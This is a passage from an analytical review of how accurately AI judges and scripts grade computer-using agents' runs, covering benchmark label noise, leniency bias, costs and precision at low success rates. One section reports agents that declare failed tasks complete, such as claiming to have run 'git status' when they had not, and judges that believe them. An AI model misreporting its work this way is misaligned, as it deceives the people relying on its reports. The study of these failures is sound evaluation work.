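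For the Browserbase part of CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57 between human annotators on whether the run succeeded. Low agreement is not surprising, because annotators have to rely heavily on their own judgment of what a reasonable user would accept. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, agents and annotators, so these figures don't show how much of the gap in agreement comes from the definition of success.

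### The highest meaningful score

If some labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will score below 100%. The agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how far below. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 89.3% gives a labeller accuracy of a ≈ 94%. Most runs in AgentRewardBench have a single labeller, so a reward model that was always right might score about 94% there. The same formula gives about 91% for one OSReward annotator. The final OSReward labels should be more accurate than that, because they combine three opinions with a review of the disputed runs.

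However, annotators' mistakes are not fully independent, since several people can overlook the same detail. The two-stage labelling in CUAVerifierBench suggests that this happens. After annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgments on success, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues interpret these changes as corrections of judgments in which annotators had missed a failure. If so, people who judge without the verifier are too lenient, and agreement between them can't reveal this. But some annotators may simply have deferred to a detailed explanation, which would make the revised labels too favourable to the verifier.

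The paper's claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other relies on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and the combined human labels on the Browserbase runs. In their separate analysis of the two stages, Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39 before the annotators saw the verifier's verdict and 0.63 afterwards. The 0.39 figure is the more independent test, and it is clearly below the range of 0.53 to 0.57 for agreement between people.

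The problem is greatest for OSReward-Hard, the subset chosen mainly from runs on which annotators had split. When three annotators split over a yes-or-no question, at most two of them can agree with the senior reviewers' final label. A single annotator would therefore have matched the final labels on at most 67% of the split runs on average, and on fewer if the reviewers sometimes sided with the minority.

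The subset also contains runs on which the annotators were unanimous. If they disagreed on between half and three quarters of its runs, a single annotator could have matched at most 75% to 83% of the labels. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 69.7%. This low score therefore doesn't show that the judge is far worse than a trained person seeing a run for the first time.

A reward model could still do better than a single annotator, because the final labels also reflect the senior reviewers' more careful work. But Sun and colleagues report agreement only for the first round of labelling, so we don't know how often a second panel would have reached the same verdicts. This makes small differences between judges hard to interpret. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 on OSReward-Hard by 2.4 percentage points, or about seven runs out of 284, and a few debatable labels could reverse their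 order.

### Where scripts and people disagree

Scripts that check agents' runs avoid disagreements between annotators, because the same script gives the same result every time. But they can be consistently wrong. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The script rejected the run because it required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

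Lù and colleagues compared the official scripts with their experts' labels and found a precision of 83.8% but a success recall of 55.9%. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages. The experts counted 295 successes among the 1,106 test runs, of which the scripts accepted 165 and rejected 130. The scripts also accepted 32 runs that the experts considered failures. GPT-4o, the most precise model judge in the study, made 156 mistakes, compared with the scripts' 162, but 106 of its mistakes were false positives.

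The scripts' errors distort comparisons between agents because they lowered some agents' success rates more than others', as the following success rates show. Llama's overall figures exclude VisualWebArena, which it did not attempt.

| Agent | WebArena, experts | WebArena, scripts | WorkArena++, experts | WorkArena++, scripts | Overall, experts | Overall, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 18.4% | 8.1% | 33.0% | 20.4% |
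| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 4.6% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 13.8% | 11.5% | 22.3% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 3.5% | 17.0% | 13.3% |

On WebArena, Claude's success rate is 24 percentage points lower when judged by the scripts than by the experts, while Qwen's is only 4 points lower. The scripts also rank Qwen above GPT-4o, whereas the experts rank GPT-4o higher. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the scripts put Qwen ahead by only three tasks out of 78. The overall results are more convincing, since GPT-4o leads Qwen by 9 points according to the experts but trails it by about 3 according to the scripts. The rankings possibly differ because some agents tend to answer in sentences and others in the short form that an exact match requires.

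These comparisons assume that the experts were right. If the experts were too lenient, as the eight rejected runs in the sample of 30 might suggest, the scripts were better than they look. Suppose the same share of all 295 successes were really failures, and the scripts had correctly rejected every one. Script recall would rise from 55.9% to about 76%. Even under this assumption, which favors the scripts, they would have missed about a quarter of the real successes.

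Some scripts are more accurate than this. On the basic WorkArena tasks, the scripts accepted 34 of the 37 successful runs and no failed ones. On WebArena, they accepted only 64 of 119 successes and wrongly accepted 17 failures. The quality of the individual checks seems to matter more than whether a program or a person does them.

### When a judge contradicts a script

Sun and colleagues ran their judges on three existing benchmarks and compared the verdicts with those of the handwritten scripts. They decided that a judge could replace a script if the two agreed about 90% of the time. The best judges came close to that threshold on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and within about 6 points of it on WebArena, but they fell well short on OSWorld. This fits the pilot study, in which the best judges disagreed with existing scripts on about a quarter of desktop verdicts.

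On OSWorld, 88% of what Sun and colleagues count as judge errors were cases where the judge accepted a run that the script rejected. They interpret this as leniency by the judges, but an overly strict script would produce the same pattern. If such a comparison included the Acadia run, a judge's correct acceptance of it would count as a false positive.

Evidence suggests that much of the error lies with the judges. Their disagreements with the scripts are concentrated in long runs, where the last five screenshots often can't show whether everything was done, and in applications where the result is hard to verify. Sun and colleagues also find that judges are too lenient when tested against OSReward's human labels. But the scripts cause some of the disagreement, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judges are probably somewhat more accurate than their agreement with the scripts suggests.

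The best judges agreed with WebArena's scripts on about 84% of runs, which may be better than it looks, since the experts in AgentRewardBench agreed with WebArena's scripts on only 77%. The two studies used different runs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, 90% agreement with these scripts may be an unreasonable target, because a judge might have to copy the scripts' mistakes to reach it.

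### An audit of programmatic checks

Scripts can also be too lenient. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an audit by Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. The audit covered the checks for 38 office tasks from Scale's own training data, in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and for tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark.

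Scale used coding models to write 603 programmatic checkers. Each gave full marks to the reference answer for its task, a common test of a checker. The team then took the deliverables for 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each, the kind of error that could make a financial memo useless. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score remained a perfect 1.0. In the other 13, the checker detected the wrong number, but this was only one item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by 0.4% to 10.7%.

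This experiment shows clearly that accepting the reference answer is weak evidence that a checker works. The checkers were Scale's own, written by models, so the result doesn't show that the handwritten scripts of public benchmarks are equally lenient.

Shi and colleagues describe two flawed tasks in OSWorld 2.0 but don't say how many of the tasks they examined had problems. In one, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The script compares the result with a single reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model gets 0 on this task and two weaker models get 1. In the other, the agent has to schedule a meeting, and a small difference in timing or formatting gives the same score as doing nothing.

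Scale has a commercial interest in these conclusions, since the audit recommends combining human-written criteria with tested checks, which is how Scale says it builds its own graders. But the audit also reports problems with Scale's own judge, which gave three identical outputs scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. The programmatic checker gave all three the same score.

Shi and colleagues also report that their checkers and judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. The figure excludes items that the judge had failed, so it doesn't show whether the checkers were too lenient.

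### Script verdicts as ground truth

Suppose a benchmark used the scripts' verdicts on AgentRewardBench's 1,106 test runs as its labels, and a reward model matched the experts' verdict on every run. If the experts are right, the reward model would have made no mistakes, but it would look very lenient. It would accept 295 runs, and only 165 of them would be labeled successes. Its measured precision would be 55.9% and its success recall 83.8%, which are the scripts' precision and recall against the experts, swapped.

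The same problem could affect OGRBench, which takes its labels from checking rules. If those rules were as unreliable as the scripts in AgentRewardBench, a perfect reward model would score about 85% on it. That score could be higher or lower in practice, because the rules come from a different mix of benchmarks. Among reward models that score around that level, one that better matches the rules' strictness could rank above one that judges more accurately.

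Scripts are more defensible as labels if people have checked them first. The *WebArena Verified* audit repaired faulty checks this way, and corrupting correct answers, as Scale did, is an easy way to find checks that accept wrong answers. A benchmark's builders could also have people review a random sample of the runs on which strong judges and scripts disagree, to estimate how many apparent judge errors are really script errors without labelling every run.

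Replacing every script with a human annotator would create other errors, because screenshots don't always show the result. In the GIMP task, for example, they don't show the size of the compressed picture. For tasks like this, the annotator needs the saved file or its size as well as the screenshots.

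## How accurate are current reward models?

In July 2026, the best judges on OSReward agreed with the human label on about nine in ten runs, but on only seven in ten of the hardest runs. Scores from 2025 are lower, but they come from models that have since been surpassed and from sets of runs with different success rates, so the gap is not a simple measure of progress.

### The 2025 results

When Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges on AgentRewardBench in April 2025, none had a precision above 70%. The most precise was GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, which had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. Two versions of the judge that Pan and colleagues had designed a year earlier, rerun with GPT-4o, had a precision of about 68%. NNetNav, a judge that rates a summary of the page changes on a scale of 1 to 5, had 52.5%. Qwen2.5-VL recognised the most successes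 (89.8%), but its precision was 64.3%.

Lù and colleagues concluded that the judges they tested were not yet reliable enough to select training data, because at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. This is partly because only 27% of all runs succeeded. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o correctly rejected 87% of the failures. If half of the runs had been successes, and GPT-4o had accepted successes and rejected failures at the same rates, about 86% of the runs it accepted would have been successes.

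*CUARewardBench*, published in October 2025, tested seven open-weight models, which developers can run at scale more easily than commercial ones. GLM-4.5V-106B did best, with 82.9% precision using the strict prompt and 82.0% accuracy using the relaxed one. The two larger Qwen2.5-VL models had accuracies between 71% and 77%, and the smallest, with seven billion parameters, had an accuracy of about 60%.

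The rise in precision from 70% to 83% in six months isn't evidence of progress, because precision also depends on the share of runs that succeeded, which was about half in CUARewardBench. Adjusted for this, GPT-4o's precision is 86%, higher than GLM-4.5V's 82.9%. That doesn't make GPT-4o the better judge, because the tasks, the labels and the evidence shown to the judges also differ.

Both sets of results are now largely outdated. GPT-4o, the most precise judge in April 2025, ranks 22nd of the 27 judges on OSReward.

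### Twenty-seven judges on OSReward

Sun and colleagues gave all 27 general models the same prompt and the same evidence. Accuracy on the full set ranged from 69.4% for Qwen3-VL-30B to 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 89.5%, about two runs behind. The table shows nine of the judges and, for comparison, a program that rejects every run.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy on Hard | Balanced accuracy on Hard |
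|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 92.7% | 87.7% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 68.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 54.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | 58.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 53.8% |
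| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Program that rejects every run | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 50.0% |

Every judge in this table evaluated the same runs, so it is much better evidence of progress than a comparison between benchmarks. GPT-4o made 194 mistakes and Claude Opus 4.8 made 105, or 46% fewer. The improvement came from catching more failed runs, since GPT-4o already accepted nearly every successful one.

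Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, at 90.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.0% and GPT-5.5 at 89.8%. With about a thousand runs, differences this small could easily be chance. The best open-weight judge, Kimi-K2.5, is about four points behind the leader on accuracy.

Larger models are not reliably better judges, even within a model family. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 74.0%, below the 77.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B, and Qwen3.5-122B scored lower than two smaller Qwen3.5 models.

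Of the 27 judges, 23 had a higher success recall than failure recall, so most lean towards accepting runs. GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception. It rejected 92.2% of the failed runs, but also more than a quarter of the successful ones. It ranked 15th in accuracy, but its precision (the share of accepted runs that were real successes) works out at about 88%, the highest of any judge, compared with 86% for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge from the middle of the accuracy ranking might therefore be the better choice for filtered fine-tuning.

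### What the drop on OSReward-Hard means

Every judge's accuracy drops by at least 20 percentage points on OSReward-Hard, the subset of 284 difficult runs. Average accuracy falls to 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 is still the most accurate judge, but it scores 69.7%, the same as a program that rejects every run.

Claude Opus 4.8 is still much more useful than that program. It accepts about 60 of the 86 successful runs, whereas the program accepts none. Its balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, is 69.7%, compared with 50% for the program. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also accepts about 60 failures, so only about half of the runs it accepts from this subset are real successes.

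Plain accuracy on OSReward-Hard favours strict judges because 70% of the runs are failures. GPT-5.2 ties for fourth place with 63.0%, although it accepts only 30% of the successes and its balanced accuracy is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B have mediocre plain accuracy, but their balanced accuracy is about 68%, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

Five judges, including one with open weights, are effectively tied at separating successes from failures on the hard runs. With only 86 successes, a balanced accuracy of about 70% has a margin of roughly 6 points either way. Sun and colleagues conclude that only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remain both accurate and balanced on these runs, which is true if "balanced" means that recall on successes and recall on failures are nearly equal.

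Part of the drop was inevitable because the subset was chosen to be hard. A judge's score on the full set averages the hard runs with the others, so if the team picked out the hard runs successfully, the score on those runs has to be lower. The size of the drop depends on how selective the team was. With the same judges, a subset of the 100 hardest runs would probably have produced a larger drop, and a subset of 500 a smaller one.

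Subtracting the hard subset's results from the full set's shows that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o made most of their mistakes on the hard runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made 105 mistakes, 86 on the hard runs and 19 on the other 735, so it was about 97% accurate on the latter. GPT-4o was also about 97% accurate on those 735 runs. It made 89 more mistakes than Claude Opus 4.8 overall, and 86 of those extra mistakes were on the hard runs.

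The 69.7% accuracy therefore doesn't estimate how a judge would do in ordinary use, and the 89.7% does so only if ordinary runs have a similar mix of easy and hard cases. OSReward-Hard is more useful for telling good judges apart, because nearly all the difference between a judge from 2024 and one from 2026 comes from its 284 runs.

A subset based mainly on disagreements between people contains many of the models' mistakes, perhaps because people and models find the same runs difficult. The judges' mistakes may also have influenced the selection, since Sun and colleagues describe the candidates as runs on which both annotators and judges often fail or diverge. In that case, the low scores would partly result from how the runs were selected.

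### Differences between platforms

Averaged over the judges, Windows runs were the hardest to judge on OSReward-Hard and phone runs the easiest. The comparison with older benchmarks' scripts gave a similar order.

Run length probably explains some of this, since phone tasks often take around a dozen steps, while Windows runs can take up to 100. The evidence on Windows is also limited. OSReward has only 105 Windows runs in total, so the hard subset can't contain many.

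Results for individual applications are even less certain. With the strict prompt, GLM-4.5V had a precision of 69% on LibreOffice Writer (9 of 13 acceptances were correct) and 93% on tasks involving several applications (13 of 14). Different results on a few runs could have removed the gap.

AgentRewardBench has more runs per source and shows that a judge's errors can vary widely even when all the runs take place in a web browser. The published success rates and precision figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 24% of the failed runs on WebArena but only 6% on WorkArena++. It accepted 89% of the successful runs on WebArena and 56% on WorkArena++.

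### The cost of a verdict

Judging all 1,019 OSReward runs once costs much less with other models than with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The table lists the costs Sun and colleagues calculated and each model's balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Cost of a full pass | Balanced accuracy, full set | Balanced accuracy, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $100 or $86 | 90.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.8% | 67.0% |
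| Kimi-K2.5 | $20.37 | 87.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $7.96 | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $6.20 | 84.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 87.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 88.2% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.3% | 61.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has two cost figures because the paper's main text gives about $100 and an appendix table gives $86.04. The lower figure fits better with the paper's other cost comparisons and would put a million verdicts at about $84,000.

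The OSReward team trained OS-Shepherd-9B, an open reward model, to judge computer-using agents. Its cost of $1.36 is an estimate based on market prices for models of similar size. A lab that runs the model itself would pay for computing time instead.

Sun and colleagues assume that a modest round of reinforcement learning has 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. This requires 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A project usually needs many such rounds.

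Sun and colleagues argue that the reliable judges are too expensive for training and the affordable ones are too weak. They base this mainly on plain accuracy on OSReward-Hard, where Gemini 3 Flash scores 57.0% and OS-Shepherd-9B 60.2%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. On balanced accuracy, however, Gemini 3 Flash is less than 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the hard runs and less than 2 points behind on the full set, and it beats OS-Shepherd-9B on both sets. Its price is about a fortieth of Claude Opus 4.8's.

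The cheap judge still isn't good enough for every purpose. Gemini 3 Flash accepts 56% of the hard failures, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. OS-Shepherd-9B is stricter and accepts 42% of them, but it also accepts fewer successes, so both cheap models have a precision of about 40% on the hard runs. On the full set, OS-Shepherd-9B has the higher precision, at about 82% compared with 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. The choice between them therefore depends on how much a developer minds false positives.

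### General and specialised models

In *CUARewardBench*, training models to operate computers did not reliably make them better at judging other agents' runs. GUI-OWL is a family of computer-use models built on Qwen2.5-VL, so comparing them with the original models shows the effect of the extra training. SE-WSM-7B, also built on Qwen2.5-VL, is a reward model trained specifically to judge runs.

| Model | Built on | Accuracy, relaxed prompt | Accuracy, strict prompt |
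|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | | 62.1% | 59.6% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| SE-WSM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not tested | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | | 82.0% | 80.1% |

The training helped the small GUI-OWL model but not the large one, which scored slightly below its base model with both prompts. Lin and colleagues noticed that GUI-OWL-32B wrote much shorter reasoning than its base model. They suggest that computer-use training adds relevant knowledge but weakens general reasoning, so a small model gains overall while a larger one has more to lose. This is plausible, but two pairs of models are not much evidence. The large model differed from its base model by only five or six runs out of 272, which is weak evidence that the training did harm but does suggest it had no large benefit.

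Most other computer-use models couldn't serve as reward models because they couldn't follow the instructions for judging a run. Lin and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning new ones.

SE-WSM-7B, whose training covered only 43 Chrome tasks, did worse than its base model. Lin and colleagues blame this narrow data for its failure to generalise. The model became very strict, rejecting 91% of failures but accepting only 20% of successes.

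Narrow training data may not be the whole explanation. If it were, SE-WSM-7B should at least have beaten its base model on Chrome tasks. Based on the published percentages, both models judged 21 of the 30 Chrome runs correctly with the strict prompt. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but there was no sign of one, even though some test tasks may have been in the training data.

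Training on broader data has worked better. OS-Shepherd-9B, trained on nearly 100,000 judgments from several platforms, scores 86.1% on the full OSReward set, compared with 76.7% for its base model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its balanced accuracy on OSReward-Hard is 61.9%, up from 55.9%. The larger OS-Shepherd-35B gained less, rising from 82.2% to 85.6% on the full set.

The same team built OSReward and OS-Shepherd, so the OS-Shepherd models learned to judge runs under the benchmark's own protocol, including its rules about what counts as success. General models got those rules only from the prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the format and rules.

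There is no broad comparison of current specialised reward models. Sun and colleagues left out other teams' models because each needs its own input format or covers only certain platforms. For now, the evidence better supports training a model on varied data to judge runs than picking one that is good at operating computers.

### Models released since July 2026

There appear to be no published OSReward or CUARewardBench scores for models released since July 2026. Even new benchmarks often test older judges. For example, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, published in August 2026, tested judges such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

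The closest thing to an update is a small test on AgentRewardBench in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a Scale AI paper (Subramanian, 2026). The paper is mainly about decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question without writing any text. It compares them with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6, all newer than the judges in OSReward. On 292 runs, 32% of them successful, these general models had a precision between 77% and 89% but accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

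The precision is well above the 2025 figure of 69.8%. However, Subramanian used only part of the benchmark and shortened the agents' reasoning, so the judges had less evidence than those in the original study, which may have led them to accept fewer runs. The figures imply that each judge rejected at least 91% of the failures and had a balanced accuracy of at most about 81%, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o in the original study. The newer models were stricter in this test, but the result doesn't show that they are better at telling successes from failures.

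Long runs remain difficult for slightly older models to judge. On *AgentHorizon* (October 2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, GPT-5.5 judged runs from a direct prompt with a balanced accuracy of 68.6%, close to its 67.0% on OSReward-Hard and far below its 89.8% on the full OSReward set. With Codex, a program that lets the model use tools, it reached 80.9%, the best result in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with similar programs, scored 77.7% and 76.0%. The best open-weight judge with tools, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 70.4%.

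Current models can exceed the accuracy of about 90% seen on OSReward, but developers cannot count on that level for longer tasks.

### Precision when the policy is weak

Developers often need a reward model most when a policy is still weak and most of its runs fail. Benchmarks with equal numbers of successes and failures overstate precision in that situation. In *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt accepted 77.0% of the successes and 16.5% of the failures. Suppose it judges 1,000 runs by a new policy at these rates.

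| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 83 | 82% | 47% |
| 30% | 231 | 116 | 67% | 35% |
| 10% | 77 | 149 | 34% | 23% |

In the benchmark, 82.9% of the runs the judge accepts are successes, because slightly more than half of all runs succeeded. At a success rate of 10%, two thirds of the accepted runs would be failures, even though the judge would be just as capable. There would be nine failures for every success, so even a small error rate on failures can lead the judge to accept more failed runs than successful ones.

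The same relationship is easier to see in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [b / (1 − b)] × [success recall / (1 − failure recall)]

Here b is the base rate. The last factor depends only on the judge's recalls, and for GLM-4.5V it is 77.0 / 16.5, or about 4.7. The odds that an accepted run is a success are therefore about 4.7 times the odds for a run picked at random. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they rise to only about 1 to 2.

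Claude Opus 4.8, a better judge, also loses precision as the success rate falls. Based on its recalls from the full OSReward set, its acceptance of a run multiplies the odds that the run succeeded by about 8.2. Its precision would therefore be 89% at a success rate of 50%, 78% at 30%, and 48% at 10%. To keep 83% precision at a 10% success rate while still accepting 77% of successes, a judge would have to reject about 98% of failures, and no judge in OSReward comes close to doing this.

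A judge's rejections become more reliable as the policy gets weaker. When 10% of runs succeed, 97% of the runs that GLM-4.5V rejects are failures, compared with 78% when half succeed. A judge can therefore be good at filtering out a weak policy's failures even when most of the runs it accepts are also failures.

The errors also distort estimates of progress. If a policy's true success rate rises from 10% to 30%, the rate measured with this judge would rise from 23% to 35%. The measured gain would be 12 points instead of 20, and the measured initial rate would be more than twice the true one.

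These calculations assume constant recalls, which is unlikely to be exactly right. A judge may catch more of a very weak policy's failures because they tend to be more obvious. GPT-4o's results in AgentRewardBench are consistent with this. It accepted a far smaller share of failures on WorkArena++, where 15% of runs succeeded, than on WebArena, where 38% did. Its precision was still lower on WorkArena++, at 63% versus 70%. With WebArena's success rate and the same recalls, its precision on WorkArena++ would have been about 86%.

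But a reward model's recall on failures can also get worse. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 13% of the failures in AgentRewardBench and 31% of those in OSReward, though the prompts, evidence and runs differed between the two. If a policy produces many convincing failures, the reward model's precision could be even lower than the table suggests.

A reward model's precision on a balanced benchmark doesn't carry over to a weak policy's runs. Adjusting for the base rate gives a better estimate, but a developer who needs a dependable figure has to label some of the policy's own runs. Labeling a random sample of 100 runs that the reward model accepted would measure precision to within about 10 percentage points. At OSReward's rate of 47 minutes per run, this would take about 80 hours of human work.

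## Which mistakes do reward models make, and why?

Most judges in OSReward are lenient, and their most common mistake is to accept a run that stopped before the task was complete. They rely heavily on the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, which usually helps but sometimes misleads them.

### Leniency bias

Sun and colleagues sorted the judges' wrong verdicts and found three wrongly accepted runs for every wrongly rejected one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The published recalls for all 27 judges imply a ratio of about 4.5 to one, so the three-to-one figure may come from only some of the judges.

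Error rates are a fairer measure than counts like these, which partly reflect the fact that OSReward contains more failures than successes. On average, a judge accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones, which is a clear leniency bias. But Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly balanced, accepting 11% of the failures and rejecting 9% of the successes.

The bias is much stronger on OSReward-Hard. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted all but three of the 198 failures there, and GPT-4o accepted 83% of them.

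Four judges erred towards strictness on the full set. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, wrongly rejecting about 119 runs and wrongly accepting about 45. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were moderately strict, and GPT-5 was almost balanced.

Sun and colleagues also had a vision-language model sort the errors into six kinds, and people checked the results. In three, the judge accepts a failed run in which the agent stopped short of the goal, the agent did something wrong but plausible, or an earlier error was not visible at the end. In the other three, the judge rejects a successful run because the agent took an unexpected route, the agent made detours, or the final screen doesn't confirm success.

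Accepting an incomplete task made up two thirds of all errors, partly because the category is broad. An agent that does the wrong thing, such as attaching the wrong file to an email, has also left the task incomplete.

Sun and colleagues add that this was every judge's most common error and made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, because wrong acceptances of all kinds made up only about 27% of its mistakes. The published breakdown shows seven judges, and the claim may hold only for those.

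Many of the failures in OSReward-Hard are false successes, in which the agent declares a failed task complete. In one OSReward run, the agent had to run the command "git status" in a terminal. Judges believed the agent's account and accepted the run, although neither the command nor its output appeared on the screen. In another run, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data visibly contained nonzero numbers.

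The judges made these mistakes even though the OSReward prompt states that the action history may wrongly claim success and that the listed actions may not have worked.

### Leniency in other tests

Judges are not lenient in every test. In AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o accepted 13% of the failed runs and rejected 17% of the successful ones. Most of its mistakes were false positives only because most of the runs had failed.

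Sun and colleagues, a different team from OSReward's, included a plain vision-language judge for comparison in their VeriCUA experiments. In their experiments, this judge was not consistently lenient.

| Tasks | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 40.0% |

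The prompt also affects how often a reward model rejects good runs and accepts bad ones. In *CUARewardBench*, the stricter prompt asks the model to look for redundant steps, identify the first error and suggest better actions. In doing so, the model can find a small flaw and reject a good run because of it. The more relaxed prompt asks only whether the run succeeded, so a run that looks reasonable on the surface passes more easily.

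Leniency therefore depends on the judge, the prompt and the runs being judged. OSReward gives strong evidence that leniency is common among current models under one reasonable prompt, but a developer can't assume that a particular judge will be lenient in a different setting.

### What happens when judges lose part of the record

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues reran twelve judges with parts of the input removed or changed. They measured the change in accuracy and the share of verdicts that flipped between success and failure.

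The two measures together contain more information than either alone. A verdict has only two possible values, so every flip either spoils a correct verdict or repairs a wrong one. If f is the share of verdicts that flip and d is the drop in accuracy, then

spoiled = (f + d) / 2 and repaired = (f − d) / 2

The last two columns of the table are calculated this way.

| Change | Drop in accuracy | Verdicts flipped | Spoiled | Repaired |
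|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Remove only the reasoning | 1.8 points | 11.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Change which screenshots the judge sees | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Rerun with some randomness | Close to zero | 6–9% | 3–4.5% | 3–4.5% |

The changes to the screenshots included showing the last three instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two. In a separate test with five judges, the researchers varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen. Accuracy moved by two or three points but didn't rise or fall consistently. Removing the red circle that marks each click didn't reduce accuracy.

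The last row of the table shows how stable the verdicts are when a judge gets the same input again. In the main tests, the judges used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. For the rerun, Sun and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7, which makes the choice of words more random. GPT-5.5 gave the most stable verdicts of the judges they tested.

Random flips like these largely cancel out in an agent's success rate, but they would change the labels on 60 to 90 of every 1,000 training runs. In the other rows, changing the screenshots affects the verdicts no more than this randomness does, but removing all the text affects them far more.

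### Does the judge believe the agent or the screen?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the leniency bias arises because judges rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. A judge that relies on the account will accept a failed run if the agent ends by confidently claiming success.

The ablations (tests with parts of the input removed) only partly support the first half of this conclusion. They show that judges rely heavily on the text, but also that the text makes them more accurate. Removing all of it changed about twice as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Accuracy fell several times more on the web, where an agent may have typed a search term or filled in a form on a page that the last few screenshots don't show. The text is then the judge's only evidence of what the agent entered.

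Most of the benefit also seems to come from the actions, since accuracy fell by only 1.8 points when judges saw the actions without the reasoning. An action such as typing a date into a field is a record of what the agent tried to do, so a judge that relies on it is doing more than trusting the agent's own account. However, removing the reasoning doesn't remove every claim of success, because an agent can also end a run with an action that means "done".

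The tests also treated text and screenshots differently. Sun and colleagues removed all the text in one test, but every test they describe left the judges at least one screenshot. The final screenshot often contains most of the visual evidence, so the small effect of removing earlier ones doesn't show that judges ignore screenshots.

Lù and colleagues had already tried removing the view of the page altogether, though with only one judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge always received the agent's reasoning, its actions and the web address at each step. They varied whether it also saw a screenshot of the final page, the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its elements), both, or neither. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

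| View of the final page | Precision | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% |
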